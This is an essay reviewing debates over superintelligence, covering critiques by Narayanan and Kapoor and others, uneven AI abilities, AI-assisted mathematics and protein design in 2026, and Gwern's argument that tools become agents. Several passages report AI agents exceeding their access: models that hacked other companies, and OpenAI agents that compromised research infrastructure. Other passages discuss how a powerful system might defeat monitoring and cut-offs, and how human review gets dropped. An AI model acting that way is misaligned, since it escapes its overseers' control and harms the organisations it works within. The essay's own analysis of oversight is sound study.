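Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" because people use "intelligence" to mean both capability, or how well a system performs tasks, and power, the ability to change the world. They think the two should be kept separate. Bostrom defines superintelligence by capability, but hopes and fears about it are mostly about power. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people owe their power much more to tools, knowledge and institutions than to their brains, which have changed little since long before the first cities.

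Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence. They argue that many of the limits on what an AI system can do are outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, an AI system might work out a much better tax system than any economist could, but it would have no power over taxes unless a parliament passed the plan. An improved version might produce a still better plan, but parliament would still have to pass it.

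*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* similarly argues that people's power comes mainly from having the trust and authority to make others cooperate. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the authority of the government he leads, whatever they think of his reasoning.

Arguments about superintelligence often skip the step that this distinction identifies. Yudkowsky and Soares partly address it by arguing that a system with the wrong goals would seek power, and that a sufficiently capable one might get it by earning money, persuading people or breaking into computers. The AI models that hacked other companies in 2026 got into those companies' systems without having any authority over them. Outside limits on a system can still hold, but the system may be better than people at finding their weak points.

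It matters how far AI can outdo people at tasks that lead to power. Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions about this. They said that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Elections depend partly on luck, so they think extra computing power can add little once a good team has used the available polls. In chess, by contrast, a computer can gain a great deal by searching further ahead.

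Scott Alexander, who reviewed Drexler's proposal, replied that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so it would be surprising if they had reached the limit of how well it can be done. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that he misunderstood which people they mean. They mean modern forecasters, who they say can already do far more with statistics and computers than biology alone allows, and who will improve further by using AI. But this answer makes their prediction hard to disprove, because a strong enough AI would raise the forecasters' scores as well as its own. The prediction is most useful in its original form, which limits human teams to simple tools.

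They also argue that people can control AI without first solving alignment, using methods such as monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the permissions it needs. Companies already use these methods on ordinary software and human staff. The methods work best when a failure in one doesn't cause failures in the others, but a superintelligence working against them would try to make them fail together. So the argument about safety is much stronger if they are also right that no system will become that powerful.

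Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's whole framework, arguing in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) that AI can't be treated as a normal technology if it advances as far as he expects. This doesn't fully answer them, because they base their forecast on slow institutions and say that even rapid advances shouldn't change anyone's mind. To refute them, Clark would have to show that very capable AI can bypass institutions or speed them up. Narayanan and Kapoor do admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

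### The missing quadrant

In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the question with Rishi Bommasani and took self-improvement more seriously. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) plots opinions on a chart by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow it down.

Many AI company leaders score high on the first scale and low on the second, because they expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, which is why they focus on slowing the technology. People who score low on the first scale and high on the second want to protect existing professions and rules from change. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to score high on both, and have started a research organisation, STABL, for that purpose.

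Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to explain how their view differs from those of enthusiasts and sceptics. An enthusiast expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. A sceptic replies that clinical trials take years however fast AI finds drugs, and usually stops there. Kapoor and colleagues would also ask whether trials could be made faster, for instance by doing some testing in computer simulations. If they are right that trials are the bottleneck, a prohibition on superintelligence would harm patients less than Amodei's estimate suggests, at least until trials became faster.

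In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed self-improvement. Now they and a co-author want to measure progress towards it, and they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a program can check and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test with better models, which is sensible because such results go out of date quickly.

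Their policy has stayed much the same. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient, with alignment as only one defence among many. That is good advice for dangers that arrive gradually or leave time to recover. Resilience would not help if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligence would kill everyone.

### AGI as a guiding goal

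Other researchers object to the goal because of its effect on their own field. In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse, and they count superintelligence among the related ideas with the same problems.

People fall into what has been called the "illusion of consensus" when they use the same word for different goals. OpenAI, for example, has publicly defined AGI by the work it can do, while its agreement with Microsoft reportedly defines it by the profits it earns. A researcher, an investor and a minister could all support "AGI" but want different things.

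Vague goals also produce bad science. An experiment meant to show that a system is "closer to AGI" can hardly fail, because almost any improvement can be described that way afterwards. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to separate exploring, when they look for interesting patterns, from confirming, when they state in advance what result would prove them wrong.

Another trap is to treat a choice of values as a technical matter. The paper cites Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as an example. Somebody has to decide which tasks count most in the formula, as the dispute about reference machines showed, even though the formula looks neutral.

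"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" warns of "generality debt", its most useful idea for thinking about superintelligence. Engineers take on technical debt when they save time with a quick fix that takes more work to repair later. Developers take on a similar debt when they say that a system will be able to do anything, because they can then put off deciding what it is for. A hospital that orders a program to read chest X-rays can test it on chest X-rays. If it buys a system that is supposed to do everything, nobody can test the system properly because nobody knows its normal conditions of use.

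The other two traps concern who sets the goals. Luck and incentives can make a goal popular regardless of its merit, as when companies bet on expert systems in the 1980s while most of the field neglected neural networks. People outside a few rich companies, including experts in the jobs that AGI is meant to take over, have little say in setting the goals.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend replacing the single grand goal with many specific ones, chosen by a wider range of people. They can't rule out the alternative of keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better, and they credit "Levels of AGI" with avoiding some of the traps. But they think people have attached too many hopes and fears to the term for a careful definition to control it. They also think people want AGI as a goal precisely because they expect it to unite the field, and that a field with so many purposes should avoid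 being united in this way.

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research who co-wrote *How AI Fails Us*, has instead tried to redefine the word. In a talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, in the form of people acting collectively. Bostrom had ruled out using the word for organisations such as companies. Weyl is making Engelbart's old point that improving the whole system of people and machines may be a better aim than building a machine to surpass people, but his definition also adds another meaning to an already overloaded word.

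### Who benefits from the idea

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He argues that company leaders warn that AI could end humanity to present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it. They can then ask for enormous investment and light regulation, and treat ordinary complaints about their businesses as trivial.

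O'Sullivan focuses particularly on the claim that AGI is inevitable. He writes that since the mid-20th century, people have repeatedly predicted human-level AI within a couple of decades. That is soon enough to justify spending now, but far enough away that nobody will be held accountable for the forecast. The spending then makes the forecast more likely to come true by drawing researchers away from other kinds of AI. When company leaders say that nobody can stop progress, he thinks they mean that nobody can stop them.

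Meanwhile, O'Sullivan argues, governments neglect people whom AI is harming today. Software in Amazon's warehouses sets workers' routes and monitors their breaks. Hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in poorer countries, look at violent and abusive material all day so that AI can learn to filter it out. He would rather start from such problems. He describes unions that negotiate over workplace algorithms, and Indigenous organisations in Canada and New Zealand that treat data about their communities as a shared resource, to be used only with collective consent.

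O'Sullivan's argument about incentives is persuasive. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, reports a recent example from Trump's speech to the United Nations, in which he said that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. If people believe that the winner gets everything, almost any sacrifice to win seems justified.

But a convenient claim can still be true. The motive O'Sullivan describes also fits Altman much better than it fits Hinton, who left Google before he began warning the public, or the Statement's signatories, who want to forbid the product that the companies are raising money to build. His evidence that attention to distant risks crowds out present ones is mixed. He complains that a 2023 US executive order put its strictest duties on the developers of very large models, but President Trump had revoked that order before the essay appeared, and O'Sullivan accepts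 that the European Union's AI Act regulates present harms. His claim that the choice belongs to the public is stronger, and it is consistent with the Statement's second condition, which is public buy-in.

### What a vague goal can do

Defenders of the goal can reply that research has often succeeded with vague goals. The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 aimed to simulate every feature of intelligence, and it started a field even though nobody then or since has listed those features. DeepMind's stated mission, "to solve intelligence", was hardly more exact, but the company produced AlphaGo and AlphaFold while pursuing it. The search for generality also led to today's general-purpose models, while many researchers were still building a separate program for each task.

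In most of these cases, though, a vague ambition came with exact tests. The neural network of 2012 succeeded because it labelled pictures more accurately than its rivals. AlphaGo had to win games, and AlphaFold's predictions had to match protein shapes measured in laboratories. Researchers used the ambition to choose problems and attract funding, and they used the tests to judge whether they had succeeded. This is a fair defence of superintelligence as an inspiration, but it doesn't help much with deciding when to stop, how much risk is acceptable or what to put in a law, because those decisions need a threshold.

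### What a clear definition would change

Genewein and colleagues proposed defining superintelligence as AI that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts at virtually every task.

The charge that the idea is incoherent would then fail. Narayanan and Kapoor could still say that superintelligence is impossible, as they do of some definitions, but that would be a forecast that events could refute. If no AI system could beat a good human team at predicting elections, "virtually every task" would be out of reach. If a system did beat one, they would lose one of their best examples. Their argument about bottlenecks would be unaffected, because a system could fully meet the definition and still have to wait for clinical trials.

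If the goal were defined exactly, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' objection about false consensus would no longer apply, and neither would some of their objection about bad science. They would still object that a whole field needs more than one goal.

The danger argument would also still hold, but only if the definition included more than ability. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument assumes a system that pursues goals, and a system could meet Genewein and colleagues' standard without being an autonomous agent. Aguirre's three properties fit the argument better. A prohibition would also need a criterion that inspectors can measure before a system exists, since nobody could find out whether it outperforms ten thousand experts until it was built. In practice that means a limit on computing or on autonomy, and either limit would ban some harmless systems and allow some dangerous ones.

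A precise account of superintelligence would hardly change O'Sullivan's objection. It would make it easier for the public to judge the plan, but it would not settle whether a few companies should be the ones to decide.

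## Does superhuman ability spread across all fields?

Even with an exact definition of superintelligence, it would be unclear whether any one system could meet it. Some researchers expect ability to be general, so that whatever makes a system excellent at mathematics also makes it better at law, medicine and management. If they are right, a single system may surpass people in nearly every field. Others expect ability to stay uneven, with superhuman results in some fields and poor ones in others. In that case, "superintelligence" might only ever describe a set of separate superhuman skills, such as playing chess and predicting protein structures.

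A system with jagged, or uneven, abilities could still meet the definition of superintelligence, as long as it was better than people even in its weakest fields. It might be vastly better than people at algebra and only slightly better at running a school. The disagreement is therefore mostly about a system's weakest fields, and a new record in mathematics is little evidence of how a system performs there.

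Low points matter because most jobs combine many tasks, so a system could be superhuman at almost all of them and still need a person's help. Suppose a project has 20 steps, and a system gets each of the first 19 right 99 percent of the time but the last one only 25 percent of the time. It will complete the whole project about 21 percent of the time. If a person who is right 90 percent of the time takes over the last step, the figure rises to about 74 percent.

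### Proofs from general-purpose models

In 2024 Google DeepMind used two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Two years later, general-purpose models were helping to solve problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which concerns prime numbers. Mathematicians have a good estimate of how many primes there are up to any given number, and the hypothesis tightly limits the estimate's error. For example, there are nearly 38 billion primes up to a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is wrong by at most about a million. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in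 *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that the proof is 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

Alpöge guided much of the work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier version of the problem, then directed the search towards a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof therefore shows what a strong mathematician and a model can do together, which is a little different from what the model can do alone.

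Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released their models' proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about two calculations on a square table of numbers. If the first row is *a*, *b* and the second is *c*, *d*, the table's determinant is *ad* − *bc* and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables involve many more products, about 2.4 billion billion for a table with 20 rows and 20 columns, but a shortcut makes the determinant easy to compute. The conjecture, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979, is that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

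According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that for a table with *n* rows, any calculation using only addition and multiplication needs at least about exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) steps, where *c* is a constant. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any fixed power of *n* but are still far below the roughly 2^*n* steps the best known method takes. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow, who studies the difficulty of computation, called this the field's most important result of the year so far.

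That same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists had sought one for decades. Aaronson reports that, according to the three, AI generated all the main ideas with minimal intellectual help from people. They used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model, then checked and simplified its work.

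Ability has clearly spread within mathematics, from number theory to the design of algorithms, but it is harder to say how reliable it is. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on a single day in October, according to Aaronson's blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, but a list of successes doesn't show how many problems the models tried and failed to solve. P versus NP, the harder problem that VP ≠ VNP is modelled on, is still open, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes. Genewein and colleagues' standard requires a system to beat experts reliably, and nobody has published the failure rates that would show whether the models do.

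### Protein design

Biology is a better test of whether ability spreads across fields, because laboratories have built very good specialised models for it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and many drugs work by attaching, or binding, to a particular protein. Biologists use a model called RFdiffusion to design new proteins that bind to a chosen target. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, researchers asked general-purpose models to do similar work with reasoning and ordinary computer code.

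For one target, a receptor on immune cells called IL-7Rα, the model proposed how the receptor and a new protein might interact. It then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and amino acids that would allow that interaction. Specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences for the finished shapes and helped to choose which designs to test. Onava, a protein company, made 322 of the designs in the laboratory, and 35 (10.9 percent) showed signs of binding.

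The researchers chose five targets of medical interest, and the successes were spread very unevenly among them. The Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 of the 35 successes for IL-17A, which promotes inflammation, and eight for VEGF-A, which promotes the growth of blood vessels. PD-L1, which helps some tumours evade the immune system, had five, IL-7Rα had three, and TrkA, a receptor on nerve cells, had one.

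The Chinese report 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) points out that the original RFdiffusion paper had a higher success rate, 19 percent. The two rates come from separate experiments, so they are only a rough guide to which method is better. The general-purpose models did better in several comparisons on a computer:

| Task | OpenAI's model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Small proteins that bind to a target, tested in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2, with specialised help) | 19% (RFdiffusion, earlier experiment) |
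| Designing a protein around a fixed structural feature | 43.7% (internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a chosen overall shape | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predicting how a small molecule attaches to a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The 43.7 percent score came from a model that OpenAI has not released. On the same task, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. OpenAI also warns that the models may have memorised parts of some tests, which would inflate their scores.

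A second laboratory experiment produced much higher success rates. GPT-6.2 redesigned the target-binding parts of six small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions still bound. It also redesigned fragments of five antibodies used as treatments, and 179 of the 272 new versions still worked. These tasks were easier than inventing a protein because the model started from molecules that already bound.

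The study is good evidence that one model can do useful work in fields as different as number theory and protein design, but weaker evidence that general models make specialised ones unnecessary, because specialised models did part of the work. oaoage also reports that OpenAI's models remain weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, which is what AlphaFold does. Binding is also only an early step towards a drug, which has to be safe and effective in patients.

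A user may not care which model did which part. If a general-purpose model can recognise when it needs a specialised model, run it and use the result, the combination has the breadth that the general-purpose model lacks on its own. But this works only for tasks that already have a specialised model, unless the general-purpose model can build one itself.

### Games without instructions

The models have trained on much of the extensive published work in mathematics and biology. ARC-AGI-3 is a test designed to remove this advantage. It consists of small, game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and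 the leading AI models scored under 1 percent, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3*.

Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the same setup. It reached 100 percent in a run that used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and that ARC Prize verified, according to figures Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

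The setup is the software that connects the model to the game, and changing it raised the same model's score by almost 30 points. The 100 percent score is the relevant figure for someone who wants the games solved. Results from the standard setup are better evidence of whether ability spreads, because the next unfamiliar task will not come with software that engineers have adapted for it. Claude was ahead on the standard setup, although Astra had the perfect score.

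A rise from under 1 percent to 79 percent in eight months is hard to explain if models can only repeat what they have read. But once the test was public, every company knew what kind of game to expect and could train on similar ones. The games also have definite endings, so a program can check whether the player has won.

### Tasks that a program can check

Most of the successes so far are in tasks where a computer can check the result automatically. Lean can check a proof, and a program can score a game. This matters during training as well as testing, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A model can try to prove a theorem thousands of times and learn from each result, but no program can reliably score thousands of attempts to choose a worthwhile research question. Kapoor and colleagues call the gap between these two kinds of task a "growing chasm." OpenAI's agents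 succeed much more often at some kinds of research work than at others.

A single piece of work can involve both kinds of task. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for much of her career. In messages that Aaronson published, she called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help" and said its citations were often irrelevant. The proof checker Lean rejects proofs with false steps, but it doesn't check whether a proof is well explained.

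The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came without an explanatory paper, and Aaronson expects that mathematicians will need years to reconstruct its ideas. But human experts had already worked through an earlier AI proof of a weaker version, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October. Bad writing may also be easier to fix than bad mathematics, and the companies may have put less effort into writing.

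A search for unusual elliptic curves suggests a different limit. These curves have equations of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. Mathematicians look for solutions in which *x* and *y* are whole numbers or fractions, and they can combine known solutions to produce others. A curve's rank is roughly the number of independent solutions needed to produce all the others this way. Nobody knows whether there is a maximum rank.

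*Zahlentheorie*, in the German magazine Spektrum, reports that AI found elliptic curves of rank 30 and 31, and that the last human record, a rank of at least 29, had taken 18 years to achieve. Claude beat that record in days, writes Bischoff in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. By November, AI-assisted searches had reached at least 32. But Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) explains that these searches relied on a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. They made the technique far more productive but did not settle whether ranks have a limit.

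This is a fair account of what AI has achieved with elliptic curves, but models can apparently also produce new mathematical ideas, not just apply human methods faster, at least when a program can check whether the ideas work. Despite her complaints, Moshkovitz wrote that the Unique Games proof "invents a completely new bizarre code".

### Why high scores and simple mistakes go together

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever suggested that jagged ability might come from how developers choose what a model practises. He thought this could explain why models with high test scores can still bring back old bugs.

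In the first stage of training, developers hardly have to choose the material, because the model learns from nearly all the text available. For reinforcement learning, they have to decide which tasks to include. Sutskever suspected that they often take their ideas from published tests, adding tasks that will raise the next model's scores so that it looks good when it comes out. If the model also generalises poorly, its scores will rise much faster than its usefulness at work it wasn't trained for. He also suggested, less seriously, that reinforcement learning might make models too single-minded.

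Schools can have the same problem. If teachers drill pupils on past papers, exam results improve, but an outsider can't tell from them how well the pupils understand the subject. The student in Sutskever's example, who practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours, is an extreme case.

His explanation makes high scores hard to interpret. Models could reach 100 percent on every published test because their ability was general, or because developers had prepared them for each test in turn. The ARC-AGI-3 results are consistent with both possibilities. But the models have become much more useful since 2025, which is some evidence that practice on one set of tasks helps with others.

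Companies might also remove much of the jaggedness without solving generalisation, by creating practice tasks for almost every kind of paid work until few weak spots remained. That would be expensive, but the companies have a lot of money. The method would be hardest to apply to work that no program can score, such as judging which projects deserve years of effort, so the remaining weak spots would tend to be there.

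### Whether people are general either

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and his co-authors think breadth is the wrong target. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), they argue that human intelligence is itself specialised. People look general mainly because we judge generality by the tasks people can do. Most of us can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't multiply two six-digit numbers in our heads, which a calculator does easily. On this view, an AI that matched people at everything would copy a rather arbitrary set of strengths.

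LeCun and his co-authors would instead aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that could learn to outdo people at anything important they do and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly it picks up a new skill. This is close to Sutskever's idea of a superintelligent learner, but LeCun and his co-authors are more willing to let the result be specialised. There is a practical case for specialising, since a hospital that wants its X-rays read doesn't need a system that can also prove theorems.

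Those who define superintelligence by breadth can accept that people are specialised. Genewein and colleagues require superhuman results across virtually all fields of *human* activity, so it doesn't matter that people are hopeless at many other conceivable tasks. They compare the system with large teams of specialists, so it also doesn't matter that each person masters only one or two fields. LeCun's objection is more damaging to the formal measure of intelligence, which covers every computable task.

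Fast learning could also lead to breadth if an owner put a copy of the system to work in every occupation, as Patel suggested. Together, the copies would meet the breadth requirement in most respects, and the two sides would disagree largely about when to start calling them a superintelligence. They would still disagree about discoveries that depend on combining distant fields. Separate specialists might miss a connection between materials science and medicine, for example, that one system trained in both would find.

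The protein study gives some support to both sides. RFdiffusion succeeded more often in the laboratory, which favours specialisation, but GPT-6.2 was much better at predicting how small molecules attach, which favours generality. Which kind of system is better may depend on the task and on how much money and data each developer has.

"Superhuman adaptable intelligence" is also partly vague, because somebody has to decide which tasks are "important". Its supporters also have to specify how much help a system may have while it learns. If engineers have to collect examples and write a scoring program for each new skill, they are doing much of the adapting themselves.

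### A test that could settle it

Nobody has yet run a test that would separate general ability from thorough preparation. Such a test would have to use unfamiliar tasks that no program can score, and compare the system with teams of experts. Companies would also have to enter their existing models in their ordinary setup.

The organisers might wait until the companies had stopped changing their models and then draw 50 fields at random from a long list. Specialists in each field would write a new problem, such as finding out why a town's school results had fallen or planning a study of a little-known language. A team of experts and the AI system would get the same information and deadline. Other experts would then judge the results without knowing which came from the AI system.

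The average score would be a poor guide. Suppose one system beats the experts by a huge margin in 40 fields and fails badly in the other ten, while a second narrowly beats them in 48. The first could have the higher average, but the second would be much closer to superintelligence. The case for general ability would be very strong if the low scores disappeared across fields that nobody had trained the models for. If each new sample of fields revealed new failures, then even if the same models had solved many famous problems, the view that their ability is jagged would seem right.

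Judging the answers would be the hardest part. Experts may prefer a fluent answer to a correct one, and they may fail to recognise work that is better than their own. The organisers could include some problems whose answers become clear later, such as forecasts of how a policy will turn out, but they would have to wait for the results. They would also have to pay for a lot of expert time.

Kapoor and colleagues have already run a similar test in one field, open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. This field is particularly informative because the leading companies want to automate it and have every reason to train models for it. If the same reviewers accepted a later model's papers, that would be better evidence that superhuman ability spreads across fields than an AI proof of another famous theorem.

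## Do useful tools become agents, and do agents follow their users?

Tool AI, comprehensive AI services and Scientist AI all depend on people keeping at least some very capable systems from acting freely. Many researchers doubt that people will, because a system that acts is usually more useful than one that gives advice.

The best-known case for this view is Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). The title is figurative. Gwern, a writer on AI and statistics, does not think that a route planner has desires, but expects the people who build and use such tools to keep finding reasons to let them act. The full argument has four parts:

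1. A good planner becomes an agent as soon as someone runs its plans in a loop.
2. Approving each action takes a person's time, and this delay matters more as the AI gets faster.
3. Systems that choose their own actions learn better than systems that only answer.
4. Competition rewards whoever uses the faster and cleverer system.

The point about the loop is hard to dispute, since developers already turn language models into agents this way. AISafety.info, a website about AI risk, points out that better planning tools will therefore make better agents.

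*Tools want to become agents* adds that a planner might recommend this itself. When someone asks for the best plan using the resources they have, those resources include the AI. If a doctor asked for the fastest way to find a treatment, the planner might truthfully answer that the AI should run the laboratory. The doctor could refuse, or tell the planner beforehand to leave itself out, but would have to accept a slower plan.

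### What approval costs

When engineers speed up most of a process, the part they can't speed up starts to determine how long the whole thing takes. In Gwern's example of share trading, if a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the trading speed.

Suppose a job has 500 steps. The software needs six seconds for each step, and a person needs two minutes to read and approve one.

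| What the person approves | Human time | Software time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 16 h 40 min | 50 min | 17 h 30 min |
| The 20 riskiest steps | 40 min | 50 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Nothing | 0 | 50 min | 50 min |

Few people would keep approving everything for long, because it takes almost 17 hours of human time, more than two working days, on a job the software could finish in under an hour. Making the software twice as fast would save only 25 minutes.

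Reviewing only the steps that spend money, delete something or contact a stranger removes most of the review time, leaving 40 minutes per job. Skipping those 40 minutes might not be worth the risk on a single job. But a company running 1,000 such jobs a day would need about 83 full-time reviewers, so it would still be tempted to cut them.

Reviewers may also stop being useful. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which people played with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked from the computer's suggestions. By around 2007, they were increasingly losing because of their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

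The comparison with chess works best for jobs where everyone agrees on what counts as success. A chess program is already built to win, so its player doesn't have to specify the goal. But someone reviewing a treatment plan can tell the system which side effects they would accept, and that information is useful even if the system is much better at medicine than they are.

### Whether agents learn better

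Gwern argues that learning systems need less data when they can choose what to look at next. Suppose an engineer wants to know, to the nearest degree, at what temperature between 1 and 1,000 degrees a material fails. An engineer who has to choose all the tests in advance must test nearly every degree. If each test can depend on the last result, the engineer can start at 500 and halve the range each time, which takes ten tests. Medical trials that check results as they come in can also often stop after a fraction of the usual number of patients.

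Gwern finds this kind of choice at every level of an AI system. A neural network can focus on the most informative part of its input or spend longer on a difficult question. Software can select the most useful examples during training and help design the next network. Gwern concludes that the best tools will need some agency just to work well as tools.

But these choices are very different from ordering laboratory tests or spending money. A developer can let a system decide which paragraph to read twice without giving it access to anything outside the computer. The argument shows that good tools make choices, but most of those choices are harmless.

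Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and just answer the question. The proof assumes, as Gwern partly acknowledges, that the agent has learned when not to act, and its owners worry that it may not have. Similarly, many companies require a second signature on payments, even though a treasurer with sole control of the bank account could in theory do at least as well.

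Progress since 2016 supports both sides. Language models got much of their ability from predicting text that people had written, which involves no action in the world. Developers then added reinforcement learning, which has driven recent gains in mathematics and programming. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that such training also tends to make systems more driven, whether or not their developers want that.

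### Who controls the loop

The main reply is that people make every decision that turns a tool into an agent. A developer writes the loop, an owner grants permissions and pays for the computing, and legislators decide who is liable for damage. There are also many levels of autonomy between giving advice and acting freely. Trading algorithms buy and sell without approval, but firms can limit what they trade and switch them off.

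Liability rules can change whether a firm saves money by dropping human review. Suppose dropping it saves $40 a job, but one unreviewed job in 10,000 causes $1 million of damage that a reviewer would have prevented, an average of $100 a job. If the firm has to pay for the damage, keeping the reviewer is cheaper. If the victims bear the cost, competition will favour firms that drop the review.

Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some fields, but adds that "the pressure will always be there". OpenAI illustrated both points in 2026, when it took permissions away from its agents but kept using them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, it shut down a service it used for training on 20 July after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It brought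 some of the work back under tighter security and paused for two weeks reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release.

The reply is weaker for models that anyone can download. AISafety.info expects that some people will build agents "for the heck of it", even if most AI systems remain tools. A law could make hospitals review every prescription, but it couldn't easily stop a hobbyist from writing a loop that turns a model into an agent. Gwern was therefore right to expect agents to become common, but they won't necessarily take over every important job, because hospitals, banks and armies can have rules that hobbyists don't.

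### How much research agents do unaided

On 18 November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. It grouped the tasks by how long each would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

| Time a person would need | Finished unaided in March | Finished unaided in October |
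|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, and on the longer ones it nearly tripled. Success also varied widely by type of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models.

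OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed the tasks they gave the agents, so the rise in the success rate may not reflect ability alone. Researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work, which would lower the rate, or they may have learned to avoid giving them jobs that agents fail at, which would raise it. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as maintaining that "humans are still central to AI development".

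People have often stayed involved because the agents needed help. Help Net Security reports that in OpenAI's earlier figures, from January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks required at least one human intervention. This kind of oversight will disappear as agents improve unless someone decides to keep it for safety.

OpenAI's researchers would also be reluctant to give the agents up. When asked a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would lose 30 percent of their team's computing power or 40 percent of its staff to keep them. People may exaggerate when they don't have to choose, but Gwern predicted this preference.

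### How long a task agents can complete

The best-known independent measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's "50 percent time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. The fitted curve has the form

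P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the agent should complete half of all two-hour tasks, a third of four-hour tasks and 80 percent of half-hour tasks.

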